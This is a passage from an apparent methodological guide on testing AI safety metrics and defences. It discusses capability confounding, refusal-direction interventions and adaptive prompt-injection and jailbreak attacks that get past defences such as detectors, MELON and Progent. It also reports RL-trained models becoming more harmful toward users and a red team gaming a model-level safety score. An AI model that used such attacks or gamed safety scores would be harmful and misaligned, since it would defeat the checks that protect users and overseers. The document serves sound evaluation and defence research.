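Readers need to know how many scores and settings a researcher tried, including the ones that failed, because a score can succeed by chance. If a researcher tries ten unrelated scores on five models, and each score has a 1 in 5 chance of picking the model that holds out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Lee and colleagues tested other ways of weighting the layers and report that the result held.

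The size of the training set matters more for them. Gemma and Qwen-2.5-14B tie as the most resistant models at 5 examples, Qwen-2.5-3B is the most resistant at 10, Tulu at 25 and Gemma at 200. The models do not differ in resistance at 50, 100 or 150. The match with GFS is therefore clear at only one of the seven sizes.

Prompt format also affects the scores. Lee and colleagues computed the GFS ranking from prompts without a chat template. Adding the template raises the largest separation in Mistral-7B-v0.3 from 2.7 to 6.2. They advise against mixing scores from the two formats. For a chatbot, the score with the template seems more relevant.

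One way to test a correlation is to fix a prediction in advance and check it on new models. Lee and colleagues took a step toward this by adding three initially safe models to their original four. All three had a higher GFS than Gemma and all lost their refusals, as expected from their GFS. But earlier studies had already shown that fine-tuning removes refusals from most models, so anyone who knew those studies would have predicted the same result without GFS. A much stronger test would be to find new models with a low GFS and check whether they keep refusing after fine-tuning.

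To test the correlation on new models, the tester should publish their scores before fine-tuning any of them, along with the prompt format, the size of the training set, the judge and the result that would count as failure. The new models should come from families that were not used to design the score. Testing ten families with varied outcomes would probably be more informative than testing another twenty versions of Qwen.

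### General capability as a common cause

A confounder influences both the score and the outcome, so they vary together even if neither affects the other. General capability is the first confounder to check for in language models, because models with more parameters and more training differ from weaker ones in many ways.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined how closely safety benchmarks follow capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, and took this as each model's capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation,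 which depends only on how the models rank, between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark.

The correlation with capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two alignment benchmarks were much like additional capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues use the term safetywashing for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. A developer could easily do this with either benchmark by training a larger model and reporting the higher score, without any work on safety.

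A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general ability means that the benchmark gives little information beyond that ability. The benchmark may still measure safety, because more capable models may be safer in some respects. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low, but they warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random numbers would also have a low correlation.

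If a tester has capability scores for enough models, partial correlation shows how much of a relationship remains when capability stays the same. Write r_so for the correlation between the score and the outcome, r_sc for the score and capability, and r_oc for the outcome and capability. The partial correlation is

(r_so − r_sc · r_oc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_oc²)).

Suppose a safety score and an outcome have a correlation of 0.6. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, the partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about −0.11, so capability accounts for the whole relationship. If each has a correlation of 0.4 with capability, the partial correlation is 0.44 / 0.84, or about 0.52, so most of the original correlation remains. Five models are too few for this adjustment. In the GFS test, we can at least rule out that resistance simply increases with size, because Qwen-2.5-14B lost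 all its refusals despite being larger than Gemma-2-9B.

The influence of capability can also reverse between settings. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) took eleven of the models from *Safetywashing* and trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce answers that earn a higher reward. Simulated users gave the reward, and half of them preferred answers with harmful consequences, such as encouragement to start smoking. The researchers then measured how much more harmfully each model treated the users with harmful preferences than it treated the others. The table shows how this measure correlates with what they knew about each model before training. A positive number means that models with a higher value did more harm after training. Higher benchmark scores are supposed to mean safer models.

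| | Therapy chatbot | General advice | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Sycophancy benchmark | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Discrimination benchmark | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| Jailbreak benchmark | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |

Larger models appeared safer under this kind of training in the therapy chatbot setting but less safe in the general advice setting, so a researcher who tested only one would have missed the reversal. Eshuijs and colleagues traced it to details of the settings, including whether the model was cast as a therapist and whether it had to infer what the user wanted to hear.

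Comparing seven safety benchmarks with the harmful behaviour in all three settings gives 21 correlations. Three were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. Two of the three involve the discrimination benchmark and have opposite signs. The third is the sycophancy benchmark's correlation of −0.87 in the general advice setting, which makes sense because the harmful strategy there is telling users what they want to hear.

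Even this result is hard to separate from capability. Two measures that correlate with the same outcome at −0.87 and +0.90 must also correlate with each other, with a coefficient of −0.57 or stronger. With eleven models, it would be hard to tell whether the sycophancy benchmark adds any information beyond the capability score.

### What benchmarks with the same label have in common

Researchers can also use correlations to check what a benchmark measures. Convergent validity means two tests of the same property agree about which models have more of it. Discriminant validity means tests of different properties agree less. Desai and colleagues applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks, 39 on safety and 17 on capability. They dropped four benchmarks that barely distinguished between models and four whose results depended too much on how models formatted their answers.

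Capability benchmarks for the same property ranked models similarly, but their rankings were about as similar to those from benchmarks for other capabilities. Safety benchmarks often ranked models differently even when they had the same label. The correlation between two tests of the same property, whether refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, was frequently close to zero or negative. A model's good result on one refusal benchmark may therefore be of little use for predicting its rank on another.

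The safety benchmarks may still be well made. Desai and colleagues point out that a word like "bias" may cover several properties that have no reason to correlate. General ability may also explain part of the agreement between capability benchmarks. Desai and colleagues didn't remove its influence, but they suggest doing so in future work.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks came from how they score answers. In a regression on pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format (multiple choice, exact match or a language model as judge) had about twice the weight of a shared label, 0.275 against 0.138. A new safety score may therefore correlate with an established benchmark because the same kind of judge scored both. A tester can check this by repeating the comparison with a benchmark that uses another format.

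One widely reported bias benchmark, BBQ, seems to measure reasoning. For example, a model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is then asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Gringras found that answer options affected results on a bias benchmark, which is another reason for caution about such scores.

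Tests of refusal and over-refusal did appear to measure different things. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A score that predicts refusal may therefore measure a general reluctance to answer, so testers should also check it against harmless requests.

### What an intervention adds

An intervention changes one thing inside a model and leaves the rest alone. Because the tester compares the model with itself, differences in size, developer or training data can't explain the result. Lee and colleagues ran such a test on six models. They removed one direction from each model's activations at the layer with the strongest separation while the model was writing, and measured how many of 100 harmful requests it still refused.

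| Refusal rate | No change | GFS direction (v) removed | Known refusal direction (r) removed | Leading ordinary component removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 17% | 14% | **2%** | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86% | 86% | **68%** | 84% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 31% | **9%** | **13%** | **8%** | 28% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 22% | 11% | **6%** | 17% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4% | 5% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
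| Gemma-2-9B | 96% | 96% | 92% | 93% | 96% |

Bold marks cases where the confidence interval lies entirely below the unchanged model's. The "leading ordinary component" is the direction in which the aligned model's activations vary most, computed without comparison to the base model.

The random direction made almost no difference, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the large drops. In four of the six models, at least one direction clearly affects refusal. This is good evidence that refusal depends partly on a few directions, and that the most important one differs between models.

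It is much weaker evidence for GFS. The directions GFS uses clearly mattered in only one of the six models, while the refusal direction, which lowers a model's GFS when it overlaps with them, clearly mattered in three. In Gemma, whose resistance is the main evidence for the score, no removal clearly reduced refusal, even though its refusal rate was 96% and could have fallen a long way.

GFS combines separation, depth and overlap across all the layers, so removing one direction at one layer doesn't show that the score predicts what fine-tuning will do. To test the score directly, a researcher would have to change a model's GFS while keeping its other properties as similar as possible, fine-tune both versions, and see whether the one with the higher GFS loses more of its refusals.

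*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same gap for individual prompts. It uses graphs to map which internal features influence which others while Llama-2-7B-chat processes a prompt. The study compared the graphs for 30 pairs of prompts, each made up of a benign prompt and a related attack. Four of the attacks succeeded. Of four measures of the difference between the graphs, only "path rerouting", which is how much the strength of the 20 strongest paths changes, correlated significantly with success. The correlation was 0.461, with a 95% interval from 0.189 to 0.722.

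With four successful attacks, one case can decide the result. Wagle and colleagues publish enough figures to recalculate the correlation without the successful attack that had the most rerouting. The correlation drops to about 0.36, and its p-value rises from 0.010 to just above 0.05.

Wagle and colleagues then tried to stop the four successful attacks by switching off the three internal features that had become most active under each one. The model still didn't refuse in any of the four cases. The three features made up only about 15% of the new activity, so the attacks may have worked through the rest. These failures are evidence against a few features being responsible, but they don't show whether rerouting causes jailbreaks, because the researchers switched off features without restoring any paths. In their abstract, they nevertheless write that targeted interventions improve robustness.

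The correlation also didn't hold on other prompts. On 500 further pairs, in which the benign prompt and the attack were about unrelated topics, path rerouting was exactly zero every time, so it would have detected none of the 42 attacks that succeeded. The metric compares paths that both graphs share, and these graphs had almost nothing in common. Wagle and colleagues describe this as a limitation of how they built the metric, and they recommend it only for attacks that lead from a harmless topic to a harmful one.

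### When the metric becomes a target

Choosing between existing models by a score is less risky than training a model to improve that score. If a score and an outcome have a roughly linear relationship and a correlation of 0.5 across many models, a model two standard deviations better than average on the score will, on average, be about one standard deviation better on the outcome. That correlation may not hold for a model trained to improve the score, because training can change whatever affects the score most easily, whether or not it also affects the outcome. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

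The GFS formula shows how this could happen. A model that doesn't separate harmful from benign requests has d = 0 at every layer, so its GFS is zero, which is the best possible score. A developer who trained a model to lower its GFS might therefore weaken the distinction the model needs in order to refuse. Low scores already have more than one cause. Starling-LM-7B-alpha has the lowest GFS in a group of eight models scored with chat formatting, although its directions are the furthest in the group from the known refusal direction. Its low score must come from weak separation or from the depth at which the separation occurs.

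Experiments outside safety show a similar problem. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis, studies how to make models give the same answer when someone rewords a question. One existing method adds a training objective that rewards similar output probabilities for different wordings, and another rewards similar internal representations. Neither method reliably reduced the variation on individual examples, because the gains on the training data didn't transfer to the test data. This happened even though both targets seem close to the goal, since a model that treats every wording alike is robust to wording by definition. The second method brought together the representations of prompts with the same label, instead of different wordings of the same prompt.

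Sadrieh had more success with a method that resolves conflicts between wordings during training, rather than rewarding similarity. When a model trains on several wordings at once, some of them push the same weight in opposite directions, which happened for 57% of the weights. Resolving these conflicts nearly halved the variation on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

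A developer who trains on a safety metric can no longer treat improvement in that metric as evidence of safety. They need to measure the outcome again on the new model, with prompts and conditions not used in training. For GFS, that would mean fine-tuning the new model and counting its refusals, which is the test the score was meant to replace.

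## Testing against an attacker who adapts

A safety score may stop tracking safety by accident, when a developer trains a model to improve it, or because an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that get past whatever the developer measures or blocks. An adaptive test includes such an attacker. The attacker's measured success rate is a lower bound on W, the success rate of the best strategy possible with the same access and budget. Readers need to know how thoroughly the testers searched for attacks to judge how close the bound is to W.

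### Describing the attacker

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for testing defences against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or web page. Many defences are meant to make the model recognise or ignore such instructions. An out-of-band defence is a program outside the model that checks each action the agent tries to take and blocks those that a policy doesn't allow. Even if the agent follows an injected instruction to send money, the program blocks the payment if the policy forbids it.

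The attacker in this protocol knows the defence and its policy, can write to at least one source the agent reads, and can keep revising what he writes. He can't change the model's weights or the blocking program. Testers measure how often attacks succeed, how many of the user's tasks the agent completes compared with an undefended one, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much extra computation the defence needs.

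Narisetty and colleagues also state in advance how they would interpret the result. A near-zero success rate for a strong, optimised attack would be evidence that out-of-band defences are better than the earlier ones that failed. A high attack success rate would mean that the published figures for these defences don't measure security. The protocol sets no budget or stopping rule, so anyone who adopts it has to add both.

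The table lists what an adaptive test must specify besides the goals, settings and judge that every test needs. The last column describes Narisetty and colleagues' first run.

| Entry | What to write down | First run of the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the defence | How the defence works, including how it updates its policy |
| Access | Weights, output probabilities or text only | Text only |
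| Feedback | What the attacker learns after each attempt | None; one template, written by hand before the run |
| Budget | Attempts per goal, computing power, people's time | One attempt per case, in each of three identical runs |
| Stopping rule | When the attacker gives up on a goal | The end of the list of cases |
| Check of successes | Who confirms that an attack really worked | An automatic check of whether the agent carried out the injected task |
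| Undefended baseline | The same attacks with the defence switched off | The standard attack only |

Knowledge of the defence alone can raise an attacker's success rate. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. Their automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about MELON and in 95% when they gave it the full design.

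The number of attempts an attacker gets matters at least as much. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in an adaptive test of prompt injection against coding agents. The ASR was 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the ASR would have been 38% at ten attempts and over 99% at a hundred, so some goals were probably much harder than others, and nobody could have predicted the later figures from the first alone.

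Testers need a stopping rule because the search for a successful attack has no natural end if it keeps failing. They usually stop working on a goal once an attack succeeds, but otherwise they stop when they run out of time, money or ideas. If they spend a week on one defence and an afternoon on another, the second will tend to look stronger. Readers can allow for this if testers set a maximum effort in advance and record how much of it they used.

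Successes need a separate check because a search that optimises against an automatic judge may end up fooling it. Nasr and colleagues verified all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, shows how large the problem can be. A model scored the answers during each attack, and a panel of five other models reviewed every answer it flagged. Franco counted a success only if at least four of the five agreed. When PAIR attacked Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the flagged answers. The ASR was 7.7%, but without the panel it would have been about 49%. The panel did not see the other answers, so it could not catch successes that the first model had missed.

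### The first run: Progent

Narisetty and colleagues ran their protocol on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. The check is deterministic, but a language model writes and updates the rules, and the adaptive attack targeted that model. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, working in three simulated settings from the AgentDojo test suite: a bank, a Slack workspace and an office suite called Workspace. The researchers paired each of the first eight user tasks in each setting with every injected task.

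| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR in Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| ASR in Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| ASR in Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average ASR | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut the standard attack's success rate to about a sixth of what it was without the defense, and the adaptive attack did no better. But an attacker who knows the standard attack can use it too, so the adaptive attack's 2.6% success rate underestimates what that attacker could achieve. Taking the more successful attack in each setting gives an average of 4.8%.

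An adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one is probably a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the changes meant to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instruction. They could have checked this by running the adaptive attack against the undefended agent. If it had succeeded in 25% of cases there, the drop to 2.6% would be good evidence for Progent, but a drop from only 3% would be almost no evidence.

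The undefended baseline did help with Workspace, where a 0% ASR under Progent would otherwise have looked like a perfect defence. Narisetty and colleagues read the record of one task and found that the injected text had reached the agent, which ignored it and answered the user's question. The Workspace results therefore can't show whether Progent works. Excluding Workspace, the average ASR is about 39% with no defence, 6% for the standard attack on Progent and 4% for the adaptive attack.

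Progent also made the agent less useful. In Slack, the agent completed 20.8% of user tasks, down from 47.5%, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The agent's reduced ability to complete tasks may explain some of the drop in ASR, since an agent that fails at the user's tasks may also fail at the attacker's.

The three runs gave very similar figures, but this shows only that the same attack gives consistent results. Narisetty and colleagues call their result preliminary and say that a stronger attack could still succeed. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this kind of defence, and the paper isn't peer-reviewed. Their figures do fit those of Progent's own developers, who reported an ASR of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% in adaptive tests with GPT-4o.

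### Twelve defences and tailored attacks

Defences that rely on the model or on a detector have done much worse. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve of them, most of which had a reported ASR near zero. For each one, they picked the methods they thought most likely to work, drawing on gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the best attempts so far, and human red-teaming. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

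| Defence | How it works | Adaptive result |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 96% with gradients, 98% with reinforcement learning |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | Success in every case tested |
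| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text with a separate classifier | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

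The results for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are the easiest to interpret, because Nasr and colleagues ran both the fixed and the adaptive attacks on AgentDojo themselves. The attack success rate (ASR) was as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks and above 95% with the adaptive search. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an ASR of 2% on the same suite, and the adaptive search reached 96%.

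Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The search alone would therefore have made these defences look stronger than they were. This doesn't mean that a single person would beat the search, because hundreds of people took part, which is a much larger effort than one search.

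These results refute the claim that the twelve defences withstand a determined attacker, but they don't rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence using the procedure from its own paper, so the goals, benchmark and attack vary, and they warn that the numbers may not be comparable. For example, PIGuard's 71% and RPO's 98% don't show that PIGuard is safer, because PIGuard was tested against prompt injections and RPO against jailbreaks.

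Nasr and colleagues tested whether a well-resourced attacker could break each defence at all, so an operator can't use their results to estimate how often real attacks will succeed. They accept that detectors can still be useful because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### How much of the gap comes from adapting

An adaptive test usually differs from a fixed one in several ways. In Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack, for example, the attacking model had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. If the ASR is higher than in a test with one attempt, the cause could be learning, a more capable attacker or the extra attempts.

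Jain and colleagues removed some of these differences by changing only the number of rounds and keeping the 21 scenarios, attacking models, defending models and scoring the same. The ASR was between 0% and 1% when only the attacker's first message was counted. It was between 8.3% and 19.0%, depending on the defender, with 15 rounds in which the attacker could read the earlier replies but the defender had no memory of them.

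But an attacker with 15 rounds also has 15 chances to succeed. If each message had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of the 15 would succeed in 14% of trials, even if the attacker learned nothing. To measure how much learning adds, testers can give a second attacker the same 15 attempts but hide the defender's replies from it.

The cases must also stay the same. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on AgentDojo with five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones. The table shows the highest ASR each kind of attack reached against Qwen3-4B.

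| | Highest ASR, fixed attacks | Highest ASR, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |

Averaged over the seven defences, the highest attack success rate (ASR) rose from 21.7% under fixed attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rise was smaller, at 11.5 points. The largest increase on Qwen was for PIGuard, which had looked like one of the best defences under fixed attacks. PromptGuard's worst result under adaptive attack was no better than having no defence.

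However, He and colleagues tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, because adaptive attacks require more resources. They chose the 40 from cases in which a fixed attack had succeeded against the undefended model. PIGuard's fixed ASR of 5.7% represents 24 of the 420 cases. If all 24 were among the 40, its fixed ASR on those 40 would be 60%, which is higher than its adaptive ASR. That is very unlikely, but we can't tell from the published averages how much of PIGuard's increase comes from the choice of cases. To find out, we would need the fixed attacks' results on the same 40 cases.

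The adaptive attacks also look fairly weak. When there was no defence, at least one of six simple fixed attacks had worked on each of the 40 cases, so an attacker who tried all six would have succeeded every time. The best adaptive attack succeeded in only 57.5% of the cases. The adaptive figures may be too high because of the choice of cases and too low because of the weak search. The study is reasonable evidence that low success rates for fixed attacks can hide serious weaknesses, but the 20-point average gap isn't a good estimate of what adaptation adds.

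### When the model doesn't answer

A model can also do well in an adaptive test by not replying. Franco sent 7,826 harmful requests to Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later to Fable 5.1, using several kinds of attack. The fixed attacks disguise a request with a template or an encoding, while TAP searches a tree of rewritten requests. In the persuasion attack, another model rewrites the request once, without feedback.

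| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| TAP, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP, only attempts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, only attempts that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

TAP succeeded in 5.0% of attempts against Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8, but Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage comes largely from declining to engage. The figures imply that Fable 5 replied to only about 52% of these attempts and Opus 4.8 to about 84%. Among the attempts that got a reply, the success rates are almost the same. Under persuasion attacks, Fable 5 keeps a clear advantage even when it replies.

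The rate over all attempts is the right one for an operator who wants to know how often an attack produces harmful text, because an empty reply is as safe as a refusal. The rate among non-empty replies matters more to a developer who plans to make the next version less evasive. But this second rate is hard to compare between the two models because they replied to different requests. Fable 5 may have given empty replies to the most dangerous requests, which would leave it with an easier set. Comparing the models only on requests that both answered would be fairer.

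Even the huge gap between templates and TAP partly reflects how Franco counted attempts. Franco tried six templates on each request and counted each one as a separate attempt, but counted a whole TAP search as one. The templates produced 80 confirmed successes against Opus 4.8. If each was on a different request, templates worked on about 1% of requests, which makes TAP at least eight times as successful per request, compared with the fifty times that the percentages suggest. About half of TAP's successes against Fable 5 also came from its first step, before it had seen any reply, so much of its advantage seems to come from rewriting the request well rather than from learning from replies.

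In the persuasion results for Fable 5.1, one rewrite with no feedback succeeded almost as often as TAP, which also shows that an attack doesn't have to react to the model to be dangerous. Attacks succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, but this difference is harder to interpret because Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1.

Franco heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which develops HackAgent, the open-source tool that ran the attacks, so he has an interest in showing that automated attacks find weaknesses. The strict panel works against that interest. He also states many of the study's limits, including that nobody has checked the success rates by hand on a large scale. Sharing the verdicts and full replies with an outside team would be a good way to test his figures.

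### What adaptive results can't establish

A test's result can depend on which attack is used. In He and colleagues' study, the six adaptive attacks against PIGuard had success rates from 22.5% to 50.0%. The weakest attack had a budget of 80 queries per case, and the strongest had 200. A team that ran only the weakest would have reported less than half the success rate of the strongest.

Results for the same defence also vary between studies. The ASR against MetaSecAlign was 96% in Nasr and colleagues' test and at most 25% on Qwen in He and colleagues' test, although both used AgentDojo and the same general kind of evolutionary search. Differences in models, cases and resources probably explain most of the gap. An adaptive ASR depends on the model and the attacker as well as the defence.

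Different attackers also find different weaknesses. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together produced up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks as the best one alone. The target models also differed in where they were weak. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded against Opus in 60% of trials and against GPT-5.4 in 7%. A tester who used only that scenario would have wrongly concluded that Opus was far more vulnerable overall.

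The overlap between two teams' findings gives a rough idea of how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, another finds 15, and five are on both lists. The first team found a third of the second team's weaknesses, so it probably found about a third of all weaknesses. This suggests a total of about 60, of which the teams have found 30. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher.

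*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why such limits are more serious for language models than for image classifiers. Researchers on image classifiers could define an attack as changing each pixel by no more than a set amount, then use gradients to search for the worst attack. For language models, any text might be an attack, people are often better than automated searches at finding attacks, and there is no formal definition of a harmful answer. Companies also update hosted models without saying so, which can make it impossible for another team to repeat a test.

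Training a model on the attacks from an adaptive test doesn't solve the problem. He et al. trained a model on successful attacks from one adaptive method. It became more resistant to similar attacks, but the attack success rate for one family it hadn't trained on rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and a different adaptive method still succeeded in 40% of cases.

He and colleagues then developed their own defence, RETA, which trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's task. None of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against it in more than 7.5% of cases. This is promising, but 7.5% is 3 of 40 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 20%. The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for new attacks that people might find if they set out to break RETA in particular.

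A proof that a defence is secure would have to cover every attack in a defined set, including those nobody has tried. Cryptographers define security this way, for example against every attacker whose computing power is below a set limit. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can at most fail to prove that a defence is broken. Running more attacks strengthens the evidence but still doesn't prove that the defence is secure.

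Out-of-band defences can offer a guarantee, but only against actions their rules forbid. If every payment has to pass through a correct program that blocks payments to new recipients, injected text can't cause one. The guarantee doesn't help if the attacker can reach their goal through permitted actions, or if the harm is a misleading summary that the user believes. When a language model writes the rules, as in Progent, someone also has to test whether an attacker can influence those rules.

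### Testing a score adaptively

An adaptive test measures whether a safety metric's score still tracks the outcome when someone chooses inputs to separate the two. Luo and colleagues' classifier for successful jailbreaks hasn't been tested this way. Detectors that read a model's internal states have failed such tests, and *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) concludes that strong detection of non-adaptive attacks doesn't imply robustness against adaptive ones.

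If the score controls a filter, the attacker needs a harmful answer and a score below the threshold, so testers should count only attacks that achieve both. Nasr and colleagues did this for Data Sentinel, where the attacker had to get past the detector and make the model carry out a different task.

To see what the filter adds, testers can compare three conditions with the same goals, budget and judge. Suppose attackers succeed on 60 of 100 goals when there is no filter. With the filter in place, attackers who don't know about it succeed on 12, and attackers who know about it and see the score after each attempt succeed on 45. The filter then reduces successes by 80% against attackers who don't know about it but by only 25% against those who do, and a fixed test could have shown only the 80% reduction.

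AUROC is a poor summary of a test with adaptive attacks because it depends on how many of them the tester includes. Suppose a score ranks every ordinary successful attack above all the failed attacks, and every adaptive success below them. The AUROC is 0.9 if a tenth of the successes are adaptive and 0.5 if half are. The adaptive attacker gets through just as easily in both cases, so its success rate at the threshold the filter uses is more informative.

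The judge must also be independent of the score. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence rejects every answer that a particular judge would label unsafe. If the tester uses the same judge, the defence gets a perfect result however many harmful answers the judge misses. A milder version of this problem can occur when a developer trains an internal score on one judge's labels, because attacks that get past that judge may also get past the score. People should read a sample of the answers that both the score and the judge rate as safe.

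A score for a whole model, such as the Geometric Fragility Score, needs to be tested against a different kind of attacker, one who wants an unsafe model to pass and can change the model itself. The testers try to produce a model that scores well but still loses its refusals after a little fine-tuning. If they can do this with realistic resources, a regulator or customer can't rely on the score when the developer knows about it and has a reason to want the model to pass.

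## Wording the claim to match the evidence

A customer or regulator who can't rerun a test has to rely on the tester's description of it. If that description overstates the result, it can mislead them even when the test was careful. The table pairs seven common claims with the minimum evidence needed to support each.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "Scored X on this set" | One complete run, with the prompts, settings, number of attempts and judge on record | All other prompts, and whether the judge was right |
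| "Safer than model B on this distribution" | The same protocol on both models, prompts sampled from the distribution, known error rates for the judge on both models, and an interval for the difference that excludes zero | Other distributions, and attackers who adapt |
| "The score ranks harmful prompts above benign ones" | An AUROC clearly above 0.5 on new prompts, with the same formats and wrappers in both groups | Whether the model complies |
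| "The score predicts success on new attack families" | The model's own answers to attacks from families absent from training, and a ranking clearly better than chance and than a simple text baseline | Attackers who try to lower the score |
| "Changing this feature changes behaviour" | An intervention on the feature alone, a clear change in the answers, and little change after the same intervention on a random feature | Whether the feature explains differences between models |
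| "Resisted attackers with this access and budget" | An adaptive test of this defence, with the access, budget and stopping rule on record, by attackers who succeed when the defence is off | Larger budgets and other methods |
| "Robust" | No test is enough, though a proof can cover a defined set of attacks | After a test, make the claim in the row above |

Evidence for one claim in the table doesn't necessarily support the claims above it. If a red team fails to break model A in a week, the tester can say that A resisted that team for a week. To say that A is safer than model B, the tester also needs a similar team to spend a week on B.

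Calling a model "robust" without specifying an attacker implies that it resists even the best strategy at any budget. Nasr and colleagues' results give readers good reason to distrust that claim. "Resisted GCG at 500 steps" is nearly as short, and a test can support it.

### An invented example

This example is invented. A research team develops DriftScore, an internal score for whole models that should be high when jailbreaks work easily. The team computes it for 12 open-weight models and measures each model's ASR on 200 published jailbreak prompts, with one response per prompt and one automatic judge. DriftScore and ASR have a correlation of 0.8. The draft abstract contains this sentence:

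> DriftScore reliably measures how robust language models are to jailbreaks, so developers can deploy models safely without costly red-teaming.

The team should first work out how precise the 0.8 is. A correlation can't exceed 1, which makes its sampling errors lopsided. Fisher's method converts it to a scale on which they are roughly symmetric:

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ · ln(1.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.099.

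On this scale, the standard error depends only on the number of models n:

1 / √(n − 3) = 1 / √9 ≈ 0.333.

The 95% interval for z is 1.099 ± 1.96 × 0.333, or 0.445 to 1.752. Converting both ends back to correlations gives 0.42 to 0.94.

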